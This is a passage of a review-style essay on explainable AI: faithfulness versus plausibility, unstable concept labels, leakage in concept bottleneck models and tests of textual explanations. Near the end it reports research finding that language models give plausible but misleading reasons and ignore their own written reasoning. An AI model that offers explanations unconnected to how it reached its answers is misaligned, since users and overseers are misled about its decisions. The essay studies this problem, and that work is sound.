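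Rudin thinks the news organization ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial program for predicting rearrest. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. According to Rudin, COMPAS may not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. COMPAS's developer keeps the program secret, so outsiders can't check by reading it.

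### Transparent systems that are hard to understand

A system can also be transparent without being comprehensible. Another constructed example is a decision tree with two tests. If x₃ is above 0.7 and x₈ is below 0.2, the tree outputs class 1, and otherwise it outputs class 2. Anyone with the two numbers can work out the answer by hand, so the tree is as transparent as a classifier can be. But if nobody knows what x₃ and x₈ measure, nobody can say what in a photograph led to class 1. If the developer then reveals that x₃ is the detector's confidence in "conveyor belt" and x₈ its confidence in "sky", users can relate the same computation to the picture.

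Lipton makes the same point about linear models. One notion of transparency requires every input, weight and calculation to have an intuitive meaning, and a model with anonymous or heavily engineered features doesn't meet that standard, even if its formula is simple. He adds that linear models often need such features to perform as well as neural networks. A weight can mislead even when its feature has a clear name. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

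Users also differ in how well they can understand a formula. *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, the paper on European law, calls a simple linear regression interpretable because a reasonably skilled user can see how the data lead to the result. But it notes that the weights will probably mean nothing to a layperson unless something translates them.

*The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes social workers who screened reports of child abuse and had a program that rated each case from 1 to 20 for risk. The program was a linear regression with more than 400 features, all of which people had chosen by hand and described in ordinary language. When the researchers showed the screeners how much each feature contributed to a score, most of the confusion and distrust came from the features. Some had baffling wording, such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE".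 Others, such as whether the family received food aid, seemed to the screeners unrelated to abuse.

A model with 400 features is hard for anyone to take in at once, which may have contributed to the trouble. But the screeners complained about the meaning and relevance of particular features, and a smaller model could have the same problem. In other projects by Zytek and colleagues, security analysts found the original network logs more useful than the features computed from them, and doctors who treat heart patients found some summary features harder to interpret than the original signals. These are the researchers' reports from their own projects rather than controlled comparisons, but they show that giving a feature a plain-English name may not be enough for the people who have to use it.

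### Explanation as an answer to a question

If transparency doesn't guarantee that people understand a decision, perhaps an explanation doesn't need it. Besold and Uckelman defend a version of this view. They reject the idea, which they find in the philosopher Robert Nozick, that explanation is a relation between things in the world that holds whether or not anyone asks. In the example of the red car, Besold and Uckelman give five answers in all, each with a setting in which it explains:

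| Answer | Setting in which it explains |
|---|---|
| It reflects light of roughly 625 to 740 nanometres | A physics class watching cars go by |
| Someone painted it red | Police were looking for a blue car and found that the car with the right number plate is red |
| No one painted it blue | A workshop has an order to turn red cars blue |
| Red is the owner's favorite color | A dealer is selling a red version of a model that is usually blue |
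| The dealer had only red cars | People are discussing the new car of someone who usually prefers other colors |

All five answers could be true of the same car. Besold and Uckelman argue that Nozick's account gives no way to distinguish the answer that explains from those that are merely reasons. They require a practical explanation to be relevant, to enable people to act in a more informed way, and to be at least approximately true.

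Besold and Uckelman don't require an explanation to be strictly true, because scientists have learned a great deal from theories that turned out to be wrong. The atomic models of Thomson, Rutherford and Bohr each explained something before physicists moved on to a better one. The story that thunder is Thor hitting an anvil with his hammer is relevant and suggests something to do, such as making a sacrifice, but Besold and Uckelman still consider it a poor explanation because it is so far from the truth. They leave open how much truth an explanation needs.

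None of these conditions requires the user to see how the system works, so a system can meet them and still be what Besold and Uckelman call a "communicating black box". Lipton similarly argues that an explanation can be informative without revealing anything about a model's workings. For instance, a diagnostic program might show a doctor similar past cases that could help the doctor make a better decision.

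*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) supports this by looking at how people talk about their own decisions. When people ask why someone made a decision, they usually want the reasons that justify it, and nobody expects a person to know every relevant fact. The paper argues that the demand on machines is "not full transparency but justification to an extent". *Bridging the Transparency Gap* gives the example of a self-driving car that stops for a pedestrian. The car could justify stopping as lawful and safe without describing the mechanism that turned its camera images into that decision.

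Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, object to explaining a fake-review classifier's decisions by highlighting the words it relied on most. Genuine and fake product reviews use much the same words, so the highlighted words often reflect statistical patterns that mean nothing to a reader. The researchers interviewed ten people about how they judge reviews, and the interviewees mentioned criteria such as personal detail, coherence and the reviewer's intentions. The researchers then instructed a language model to write explanations in those terms. In a study with 166 participants, these explanations did better than highlighted words on understandability, satisfaction, perceived trust, persuasiveness and support for decisions.

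These results concern how people received the explanations, and the language model was told to use the kinds of reasons that people already found convincing. They are good evidence that the explanations were comprehensible but no evidence that the classifier used coherence or intentions. Naveed and colleagues recognize part of this risk in warning that free-form text can persuade people too much without helping them understand.

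The watermark example shows where the argument for explanation without transparency holds and where it fails. A user who reads "factory: machine, worker, conveyor belt" can use the labels to check whether "factory" is a reasonable description of the photograph, and a label such as "beach umbrella" could make the user doubt it. The labels are equally useful for this with A and B. But if the user wants to know why the classifier output "factory", the same labels are a true explanation for A and a false one for B. Rudin makes the same distinction between understanding how a model works and understanding how the world works.

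Besold and Uckelman's conditions therefore count against treating B's labels as an explanation of its decision. The account the user takes from the labels isn't approximately true, and it leaves the user worse informed, because they would expect B to work on photographs without the watermark. Besold and Uckelman also say in a footnote that people generally don't accept after-the-fact rationalizations as adequate explanations. A user who links the labels to B's output produces something very much like a rationalization for B.

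They propose four requirements for explanations from automated systems: an explanation must communicate effectively, be accurate enough, be truthful enough, and leave the user feeling no need to search further. Researchers can check the first and last by studying users, but to check accuracy and truthfulness they need evidence about the system itself. A communicating black box can meet all four requirements, but its users can't tell from the labels alone whether it does.

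### The demand for faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers should define and test faithfulness separately from plausibility. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation the judge believes is the program's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst possible outcome, because the judge has no reason to question it.

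American credit law requires a lender that turns down an applicant to send a notice listing the principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the wording and the purpose of the law both require these reasons to reflect the actual basis of the decision. Such a notice resembles a list of output labels. The applicant doesn't need to see the whole model, but does need the list to be true. Someone who reads "late payments" may spend a year paying on time, which will achieve little if the model turned them down for something else.

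Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against inferring that an explanation is faithful because it is useful. They imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting parts of a text, choosing random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and perform better as a result, even though the highlighted items had no role in any answer. Output labels could help in the same way. If a classifier and a separate detector both struggle with blurred photographs, users can take a short list of labels as a warning that the class may be wrong, even though the classifier never used the labels.

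For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg don't want people to judge whether an explanation is faithful. Anyone who could tell would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also identify assumptions behind existing tests, including that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A and B make the same predictions on the 95 watermarked factory photographs for different reasons, so a researcher who applied this assumption to those photographs alone would wrongly conclude that A and B reason in the same way.

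Rudin concludes that developers should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes settings and build models that people can understand directly. The model is then its own explanation, so the explanation can't misdescribe the computation. She denies that such models are generally less accurate when the data consist of meaningful features. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest as well as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information. If people mistype 1% of them, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain an error. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates Rudin's rule that nobody should use an opaque model for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate.

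This argument is strongest for tables of data with meaningful columns. Rudin acknowledges that neural networks are much more accurate on images and that interpretability is harder to define there, although she thinks developers can build in some of it without losing accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg add that claims of inherent interpretability need testing like any others. Researchers had considered attention, which weights different parts of a text, to be interpretable by design, but later work cast doubt on whether the weights reflect a model's reasoning. Concept bottleneck models need the same scrutiny, because joint training can change what a concept score measures without changing its name.

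Rudin goes too far, however, in claiming that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong". She argues that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, so nobody would need the original. Her argument shows that a shorter explanation must leave something out, but an incomplete explanation can still be true. "A relied on the machinery" is true, although nobody could reconstruct A from that sentence. Markus and colleagues allow for this by treating completeness and truth to the model as separate requirements. Jacovi and Goldberg also accept that every explanation loses information. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and want researchers to work out when an explanation is faithful enough for a given use.

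### Whether faithfulness makes the distinction unnecessary

Markus and colleagues believe that a measure of faithfulness makes the distinction between comprehensible and transparent systems unnecessary. Their view is reasonable up to a point, because the main danger in the watermark example is that the user's account of B is false, and a good test of faithfulness would reveal this without the user ever seeing B's rule.

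But a low faithfulness score and a lack of transparency are different problems. If A's developers establish through experiments that machinery drives its decisions, the label "machine" is faithful while A remains opaque to the user. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) says that explanations of both transparent systems and black boxes can in principle be faithful. A transparent system can also come with an unfaithful explanation. A developer could publish B's watermark rule and still print the detector's labels next to each class as B's reasons. Anyone who read the rule would see that those reasons were false, whereas users of an opaque B would have no rule to check them against.

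Faithfulness doesn't capture comprehensibility either. A printout of the two-test tree over x₃ and x₈ is perfectly faithful, but most people learn nothing about the photograph from it. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) treats how well people understand an explanation as independent of how faithful it is. Markus and colleagues similarly list interpretability, meaning how understandable an explanation is, separately from faithfulness.

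Faithfulness is also less definite than the objection requires. Shanklin and colleagues show that established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They discuss two measures for explanations that pick out part of the input. Sufficiency is the drop in the class's score when only that part is kept, and a smaller drop is better. Comprehensiveness, which is unrelated to comprehensibility, is the drop when that part is removed, and a larger drop is better.

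A constructed example shows how the two can differ. A classifier gives "factory" a score of 0.9 for a photograph of a machine, a conveyor belt and overhead lighting. Without the lighting, the score is 0.5, whether the photograph shows the machine, the conveyor belt or both. Lighting adds 0.4 in each of these cases, but lighting alone scores only 0.1.

| Label offered as the explanation | Score with only this object | Score without this object | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
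|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Overhead lighting | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

"Machine" does better on sufficiency because a machine alone raises the score more than lighting alone does. "Overhead lighting" does better on comprehensiveness because the conveyor belt makes up for a missing machine, while nothing makes up for missing lighting. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general idea of faithfulness doesn't settle such choices, so evaluators have to justify them by what the explanation is for. A user who could read the classifier's rule wouldn't have to choose between the two measures, since the rule shows that the machine is replaceable and the lighting isn't.

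Transparency also shows users what a system leaves out. According to Rudin, COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to account for that themselves, although many may not know this. A list of the factors behind a score could be entirely faithful without revealing this omission, but a judge who could read the model would see it.

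## Testing whether the labels reflect the decision

### Changing the probe dataset

If the labels fitted to a finished classifier describe it, a different probe dataset should produce roughly the same labels. Researchers can test this by repeating the procedure with only the dataset changed and comparing the results.

Ramaswamy and colleagues did this with their scene classifier and their regression method. They used ADE20k and Pascal, which has 10,103 images in which people had also marked objects and parts. The table lists the concepts with the largest weights for five of the ten classes they picked at random.

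| Class | Top concepts with ADE20k | Top concepts with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | Grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | Plaything, road |
| Bedroom | Bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | Bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Cornfield | Field, plant, sky, streetlight | Tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Legislative chamber | Seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | Microphone, book, paper |
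| Tree farm | Tree, hedge, land, path, pole | Tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

Someone who saw only the ADE20k list for "hockey arena" would conclude that the classifier recognizes arenas by the ice and the stands, much as a person would. The Pascal list for the same classifier does not support that conclusion.

The two datasets contain different kinds of pictures. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed with little of the room visible, while ADE20k's show whole bedrooms. The regression can give weight only to concepts that people marked, and it picks those that correlate with the classifier's outputs in that dataset. If dogs happen to appear in the Pascal photographs that the classifier calls cornfields, "dog" gets a positive weight, even if the classifier would have given the same answer without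 the dog.

Ramaswamy and colleagues ran the same comparison on Network Dissection, which names individual neurons. They named 123 neurons with each dataset. Their main text reports that 60 received very different names, while their appendix counts 69. One neuron was named "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal. Two different names could both be right if a neuron responded to both concepts, but only seven of the 69 neurons in the appendix scored above the method's threshold of 0.04 for both of their names.

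For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the directions that represent a concept inside the network. Cosine similarity is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Across 32 concepts, the average similarity between the ADE20k direction and the Pascal direction was below 0.1. For "rock" it was −0.024, yet both directions were good at picking out pictures with rocks. This is possible because a network's internal space has so many dimensions that unrelated directions can separate the same pictures. They did not compare the final TCAV scores, so their result shows that the scores could change with the dataset, but not by how much.

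Ramaswamy and colleagues also estimated how much of the classifier any explanation from these datasets could capture. They reset the network's last layer and retrained it on each probe dataset to reproduce the original network's outputs. The retrained layer matched the original on 75.7% of ADE20k's images and 63.7% of Pascal's, even though it could use all the network's internal features, which contain far more than a list of objects. It matched on 89.3% for a network trained on bird photographs and probed with photographs from the same collection. They therefore recommend probe datasets that resemble the classifier's training data, although few datasets with marked concepts exist.

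Two different lists can both be partly true. If ice rinks and scoreboards usually occur together, the penalty that keeps the formula short may leave only one of them in it. Such co-occurrence can't easily explain "plaything, road". Agreement between datasets would also be weak evidence that the labels reflect the decision, because a classifier that relies on a watermark would get the label "machine" from any number of probe datasets without watermark annotations.

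### Comparing how learnable labels and classes are

To explain "bathroom" by "bathtub" is to suggest that the network recognizes the bathtub and infers the bathroom from it. This is doubtful if networks find bathtubs much harder to recognize than bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it as follows:

1. Run the probe images through a ResNet that was trained on general photographs, and record its internal features.
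2. For each concept, train a simple linear model to detect the concept from those features.
3. Rank the images by the model's score. At each image that really shows the concept, note what share of the images so far show it, and average these shares. If the only two pictures with bathtubs are in first and fourth place, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, so the average precision is 75%.
4. Adjust the result for how common the concept is, since a common object is easier to find by chance, and compare it with the same measure for the classes.

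The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. For the bird photographs, it was 2.3% for attributes such as wing color and 65.9% for the species.

These medians don't rule out that each class is explained by the few concepts that are easy to learn. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore looked at the five concepts that interpretable basis decomposition ranked as most important for each of ten scene classes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and all five of its concepts were harder to learn: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). The same was true of "kitchen". All ten classes had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the class, but some also had much easier ones. "Water park" scored 38.3%, while its top concept, "roller coaster", scored 73%.

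Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that learnability is "a necessary (albeit not sufficient) condition" for a correct explanation. They consider it necessary because a network can't base its answer on an object it can't recognize. But a network may be able to recognize an object without using it. For example, a classifier that relies on a watermark may have internal features from which a linear model could easily detect machinery.

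A concept doesn't have to be easier to learn than the class it helps explain, because several weak clues can add up to a good answer. If three detectors are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote among them is right 89.6% of the time. The comparison is also uneven, because the scene classes had a whole network trained to recognize them, while each concept had a linear model that sometimes learned from little more than ten positive examples. However, Ramaswamy and colleagues repeated the test with features from a network trained on scenes and found no significant difference. A hard-to-learn label is therefore a reason to doubt an explanation, but it doesn't refute it.

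### Changing a concept and watching the class

Neither test described so far changes something to see whether the decision changes. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that concept-based methods sometimes pick up correlations rather than causes, and they suggest generating pictures with and without a concept to see whether the output changes. When the classifier doesn't use the labels, researchers have to change the picture itself, as OCCAM does by painting over objects.

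In a concept bottleneck model, researchers can instead replace one predicted concept score with the correct value, leave the other scores unchanged and recompute the class. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, regards this as a practical test of whether the model uses its concepts as an expert would. The model passes if the predicted class is correct more often as more concepts are corrected. If the predicted class never changes, the concept scores are extra outputs that don't affect the decision.

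An edit that changes the class proves that the model uses the score, but not that the score means what its name suggests.

### Leakage

Leakage happens when a predicted concept carries information that the true concept doesn't. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes extra information about the class from extra information about other concepts. For the class, the condition is:

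I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here Ĉ is the predicted concept, C the true concept and Y the class. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Leakage is possible because most bottleneck models pass on a "soft" score instead of a yes or no. Two photographs that both contain a machine may score 0.81 and 0.97, and the final step can learn to treat the difference as a sign of something else, such as a watermark.

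In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) looked for leakage in models that grade arthritis from knee x-rays. They trained models with only one of the ten clinical concepts and compared them with an "oracle", a predictor that received the true value of the same concept. The table gives the typical error in the predicted grade for three of the concepts and for all ten together.

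| Model | Concept 1 only | Concept 8 only | Concept 10 only | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Oracle | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

With concept 10 alone, the joint model's error was 0.44, almost as low as with all ten concepts, while the oracle's error was 0.80. A score that represented only concept 10 couldn't predict the grade so much better than the concept's true value does, so the joint model's score must also contain other information about the x-ray. The sequential and independent models, which learn the concepts without reference to the grade, came much closer to the oracle. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only way for a bottleneck model to work as intended.

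They also made heat maps of the pixels that affected each concept in the bird photographs. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg color" missed the legs, even with independent training. Margeloiu and colleagues warn that heat-map methods may be poorly suited to bottleneck models. The training data could also explain the maps, because Koh and colleagues had given every bird of a species the same attributes. A network could therefore get "leg color" right by recognizing the species from any part of the bird.

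Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) report in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that separate training doesn't prevent leakage either. They trained a network to predict two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5", from a set of pictures of handwritten digits that contained no 4s or 5s, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no". They then trained a second network to decide from the two predicted scores alone whether the digit was odd or even. With the correct values, the second network could only have guessed, which is right 50% of the time, but with the predicted scores it was right 69% of the time.

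The soft score for "is 4" reflects how far a picture is from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". A 9 may be closer to that boundary than a 0, for instance, so the score contains information about the shape of every digit. The second network used this information to learn which shapes are odd. A user who saw that "is 4" and "is 5" predicted the answer well might wrongly conclude that the decision depended on whether the digit was a 4 or a 5.

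In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated data with three independent yes-or-no concepts, x, y and z. The correct class was "yes" if at least two of them were true. Someone who knows only x and y can be sure of the class when they agree and has to guess when they differ. Mahinpei and colleagues measured performance by the chance that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case. This chance, called the AUC, is 0.5 for pure guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. With only x and y, it can be worked out:

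- Half of the "yes" cases have both x and y true, and they score higher than every "no" case.
- The other half have one of the two true. They score higher than the half of the "no" cases in which both are false, and tie with the rest. Counting a tie as one half, their chance is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.
- The average is (1 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.875.

A network that received the true values of x and y reached exactly this figure. A jointly trained bottleneck model with scores only for x and y reached 0.999. Those scores were supposed to represent x and y, but they also carried almost all the information about z that the model needed, and each score alone predicted z with an AUC of about 0.75. The final step also made x look more important than it is in the true rule.

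### Repairs

Mahinpei and colleagues gave the model a spare score with no assigned meaning, hoping it would absorb z and keep it out of the other scores. The spare score didn't consistently capture z, and it sometimes also carried information about x and y. They also tried concept whitening, a method that makes the concept scores uncorrelated, but could still predict one concept from another's internal representation. Removing correlation doesn't remove all dependence. For example, a number equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1 is uncorrelated with its own square, even though it determines the square.

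A simpler repair is to round each score to a hard yes or no before the final step. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data in which the concepts were unrelated to the class. The model classified accurately with soft (unrounded) scores, which it could do only through leakage, but its accuracy fell to about 50% with hard ones, as it should. Rounding discards the model's uncertainty about each concept, so the paper's method runs the concept predictor many times with random parts switched off and averages the rounded answers. Averaging the soft scores instead brought the leakage back.

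Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts can capture a surprising amount about the data. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, however, states that hard bottleneck models can't leak "by definition", because they learn the concepts separately and pass on only yes or no. Hard concepts can also pass on information through their mistakes. For example, if a detector outputs "conveyor belt" for every escalator, a final step trained on the detector's outputs can learn that a conveyor belt without machines means "airport". The class may then be right even though the detector's plain yes for "conveyor belt" is false. Training the final step on the true concepts would prevent it from learning this rule.

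*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) reports two theories about the cause of leakage. One is that the bottleneck is too small to hold everything in the image. The remedy that follows from this theory, adding unlabeled scores, had already failed in Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment. The other theory is that concepts are entangled inside the network. Proposed remedies also include energy-based models, which learn how well an image, a set of concepts and a class fit together. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead add a term to the training objective that penalizes each concept's representation for containing anything beyond that concept.

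A low leakage score doesn't show that a repair has worked, because labels can also score low when they have little to do with the decision. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage, the extra information about the class that the predicted concepts carry, in four designs, with one training run for each. The standard bottleneck model scored 0.052, and two designs with richer concept representations scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth design, ECBM, scored only 0.002 because it predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts.

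Espinosa Zarlenga questions whether leakage should be removed. A model can't reliably classify reptiles without a concept such as "scales", and people who annotate real datasets can rarely foresee every concept a task needs. When concepts are missing, a strict bottleneck loses accuracy, but a model that lets some unnamed information through can remain accurate. He calls leakage "benign" if the model is still accurate and correcting its concepts still helps. To encourage benign leakage, he trains models to classify well when every concept is set to its correct value.

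This is a good argument for tolerating leakage in a model that people will correct by hand. It is weaker when the labels are meant to explain the decision, since a model with benign leakage may still base part of its decision on something no label names. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete set of concepts can fully explain its predictions, whether it leaks or not. This claim is hard to accept for a strict bottleneck. If the final step receives only yes-or-no concepts and has a readable formula, the user can reconstruct exactly how that step reached its answer, even though the missing concepts make the answer less accurate.

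### When a correct edit makes the class worse

The intervention test assumes that correcting a concept should help. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, show that it can do the opposite. They define the harm from correcting a set of concepts S as:

η(S) = R(S) − R(∅)

R(S) is the model's average loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, after someone has corrected the concepts in S. R(∅) is the loss with no corrections. A positive η(S) means the corrections made the predictions worse on average.

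In a hypothetical example, a bottleneck model computes 2 × machine + worker and outputs "factory" if the result is at least 1.5. It receives a photograph of a factory with a machine but no worker.

| Concepts corrected | Machine | Worker | Result | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.6 | Factory |
| Worker | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | Not factory |
| Machine and worker | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | Factory |

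The model underestimated the machine and detected a worker who wasn't there, and the two mistakes happened to cancel out. If a user corrects only the worker, the other mistake is no longer offset. Verghese and colleagues think users will usually make such partial corrections, because some models have hundreds of concepts, too many for anyone to check.

Verghese and colleagues also examine two conditions under which Espinosa Zarlenga expects leakage to be harmless. In a model with a spare channel for unnamed information, "sufficiency" means that the channel holds everything the image reveals about the class beyond the named concepts. "Localisation" means that information about each named concept stays in that concept's own score. Verghese and colleagues prove that correcting a concept can cause arbitrarily large harm even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one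 likes. The final step learned to combine the spare channel with the predicted concepts, including their mistakes, so a correction can create a combination that the final step handles badly. The proof uses artificial cases, so it shows that the conditions do not rule out large harm, but not that such harm is common.

In experiments, correcting a model's concepts did more harm when the set of concepts was less complete. Espinosa Zarlenga's training objective reduced the harm from correcting all the concepts but didn't reliably prevent harm from correcting only some of them. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a penalty whenever one more correction increases the loss. Training with both objectives substantially reduced the harm from partial correction without making the models less accurate.

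This kind of harm can occur even when the model uses its labels. The class changed when someone edited the score, so the model was using it. The edit also shows that the model used the score differently from how a person would use the concept.

### Testing text fitted to a classifier

When a system generates free text, there may be no concept score to edit, but researchers can still check whether the text changes with the class. If a classifier finds several classes in one photograph, the explanation for each class should name different things.

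Yamauchi and colleagues used this idea to criticize Text-To-Concept, the earlier method that gave "cushions" as the explanation for a cat. Text-To-Concept translates the classifier's features for the whole photograph into phrases, ignoring the predicted class. On photographs with several objects, its phrases for the class "person" were "sedan shape", "dashboard" and "steering wheel", while Yamauchi and colleagues' own method, TEXTER, gave "hairstyle", "hair" and "facial expression". In another case, a classifier mistook a water snake for a stick insect. Text-To-Concept produced one set of phrases for the photograph, while TEXTER could produce a set for each class, including "slender antennae" for the stick insect. Both methods chose from the same list of phrases, which covered both classes, so TEXTER had to select the appropriate ones.

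A phrase may fit the class without describing what the classifier based its decision on, since anybody could guess that a stick insect has slender antennae. Yamauchi and colleagues' main measurements don't establish whether the phrases reflect the decision, because they compare the phrases with artificial images that TEXTER itself generates to represent the features behind the decision. These images favor TEXTER, which selects its phrases to match them. On one such measure, for a network called ResNet-50, TEXTER scored 0.238 and Text-To-Concept 0.231. When the researchers used the original photographs instead, Text-To-Concept scored higher, 0.317 to 0.311.

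A further test in the paper's appendix measures the classifier's response directly:

1. A separate program marks the regions of the photograph that best match each phrase.
2. For the insertion score, the researchers start with a blank image and gradually add these regions, best matches first. The score is higher if the classifier's confidence in the class rises quickly.
3. For the deletion score, they start with the photograph and gradually remove the regions. The score is lower if confidence falls quickly.

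| Network | Phrases from | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Random choice | 0.469 | 0.278 |
| ResNet-18 | Text-To-Concept | 0.476 | 0.274 |
| ResNet-18 | TEXTER | 0.508 | 0.246 |
| ResNet-50 | Random choice | 0.482 | 0.300 |
| ResNet-50 | Text-To-Concept | 0.481 | 0.308 |
| ResNet-50 | TEXTER | 0.490 | 0.280 |

TEXTER did best on both scores for all five networks. On ResNet-50, Text-To-Concept did slightly worse than phrases drawn at random from the same list, which supports the complaint that the method describes the picture rather than the decision. But TEXTER's lead over random phrases was small, especially on ResNet-50. Most phrases on the list describe the predicted object in some way, so even a random choice often points to the right part of the photograph.

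The test can't distinguish phrases that refer to the same region. Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge that "cat body" and "striped pattern" cover much the same pixels, so removing those pixels shows only that something there mattered. They also say the field has no widely accepted test of whether textual explanations are faithful.

### Features that a language model writes with its class

When Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues asked language models to list features along with the class, average accuracy was about 93.1%, less than a percentage point below the accuracy with the class alone. Accuracy fell more with formal-logic explanations, mostly because Qwen3 VL 8B dropped from 95.1% to 83%. LLaMA 4 Scout did slightly better with formal logic than without an explanation.

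Another language model graded the explanations from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. The feature lists averaged 4.99 for being easy to understand and 4.81 for naming only things visible in the photograph, but 3.62 for naming features that distinguish the chosen class from the alternatives. A list can therefore describe the photograph clearly and accurately but give little reason to choose one class over another.

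This last quality was also the one most consistently associated with correct classifications, with a correlation of 0.30 to 0.35 for every type of explanation except formal logic, where it was 0.21. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues interpret this as a sign that a model which has found the distinguishing evidence can both classify correctly and describe that evidence. But the correlation could also arise if models wrote their lists purely to justify their answers, because a list supporting the wrong class would look worse when it included features that the photograph may not show. The study also reports that models sometimes name the right flower species while miscounting its petals, so a correct class does not guarantee that the list is true.

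These grades don't show whether the features influenced the class. Researchers could test that by having the model list the features before it names the class, replacing "striped petals" with "plain petals" in the list, and letting the model continue to its answer. If the class stayed the same across many such edits, the list probably had little influence. They could also remove the stripes from the photograph and see whether the class and the list both changed.

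Research on the reasoning that language models write before an answer suggests caution. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that models often give plausible but misleading reasons, and Lanham and colleagues (2023), who found that models frequently ignore the reasoning they have just written. They also cite Barez and colleagues (2025), who argued that such reasoning may differ from the computation that produced the answer and so shouldn't count as an explanation of it.

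## What users need to know to connect labels to a decision

Even when a label reflects the decision, a user may be unable to get from one to the other. Suppose a classifier outputs "brewery" for a photograph, along with the labels "mash tun, copper pipe, worker". To explain the decision by the mash tun, the user has to do four things, and can fail at each:

1. Know the word. A mash tun is a vessel in which brewers soak crushed malt in hot water. Someone who has never heard of one can't do anything with the label.
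2. Find the object in the photograph. Someone who knows the definition may still be unable to tell which of three steel vessels is the mash tun, or whether any of them is.
3. Know which classes the object goes with. Whisky distilleries have mash tuns too. A user who doesn't know this will think that the label settles the matter.
4. Judge whether this classifier uses the link. A professional brewer can recognize the vessel and knows about distilleries, but will still misunderstand the decision if the classifier relied on a beer company's logo on the wall.

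Users notice some of these failures more easily than others. They can tell when they don't know a word and look it up, but nothing alerts them to the distilleries or the logo. A dictionary or a tour of a brewery can help with the word, the object and the classes, but not with the logo, because that requires evidence about the classifier.

Doran and colleagues say the user contributes implicit knowledge, often an intuition about how the input, the symbols and the output relate. They don't distinguish how mash tuns relate to breweries from how the label "mash tun" relates to the classifier's decision.

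### Belief projection

People with no evidence about a classifier tend to assume it will judge a case as they would, a habit called belief projection. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, studied this habit with 631 online workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They told participants that a robot had learned to classify images but sometimes made mistakes. The "robot" was a ResNet-50 with a modified final layer. Each participant saw 150 photographs and chose which of two classes the network would output for each. Participants got no feedback on their predictions during the experiment.

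The network had classified 50 of the photographs correctly and 100 incorrectly. For each misclassified photograph, the two options were the true class and the class the network had chosen. For example, one photograph showed a barn, and the network had output "flagpole".

Yang and colleagues compared a control group, who saw only the photograph and the names of the two classes, with a group who also saw explanations. The table compares both groups with two imaginary participants.

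| Participant | Predicted when the network was right | Predicted when it was wrong | Predicted overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary: guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Imaginary: identifies every image correctly and assumes the network does too | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Control group (76 people) | 85.3% | 32.5% | 49.8% |
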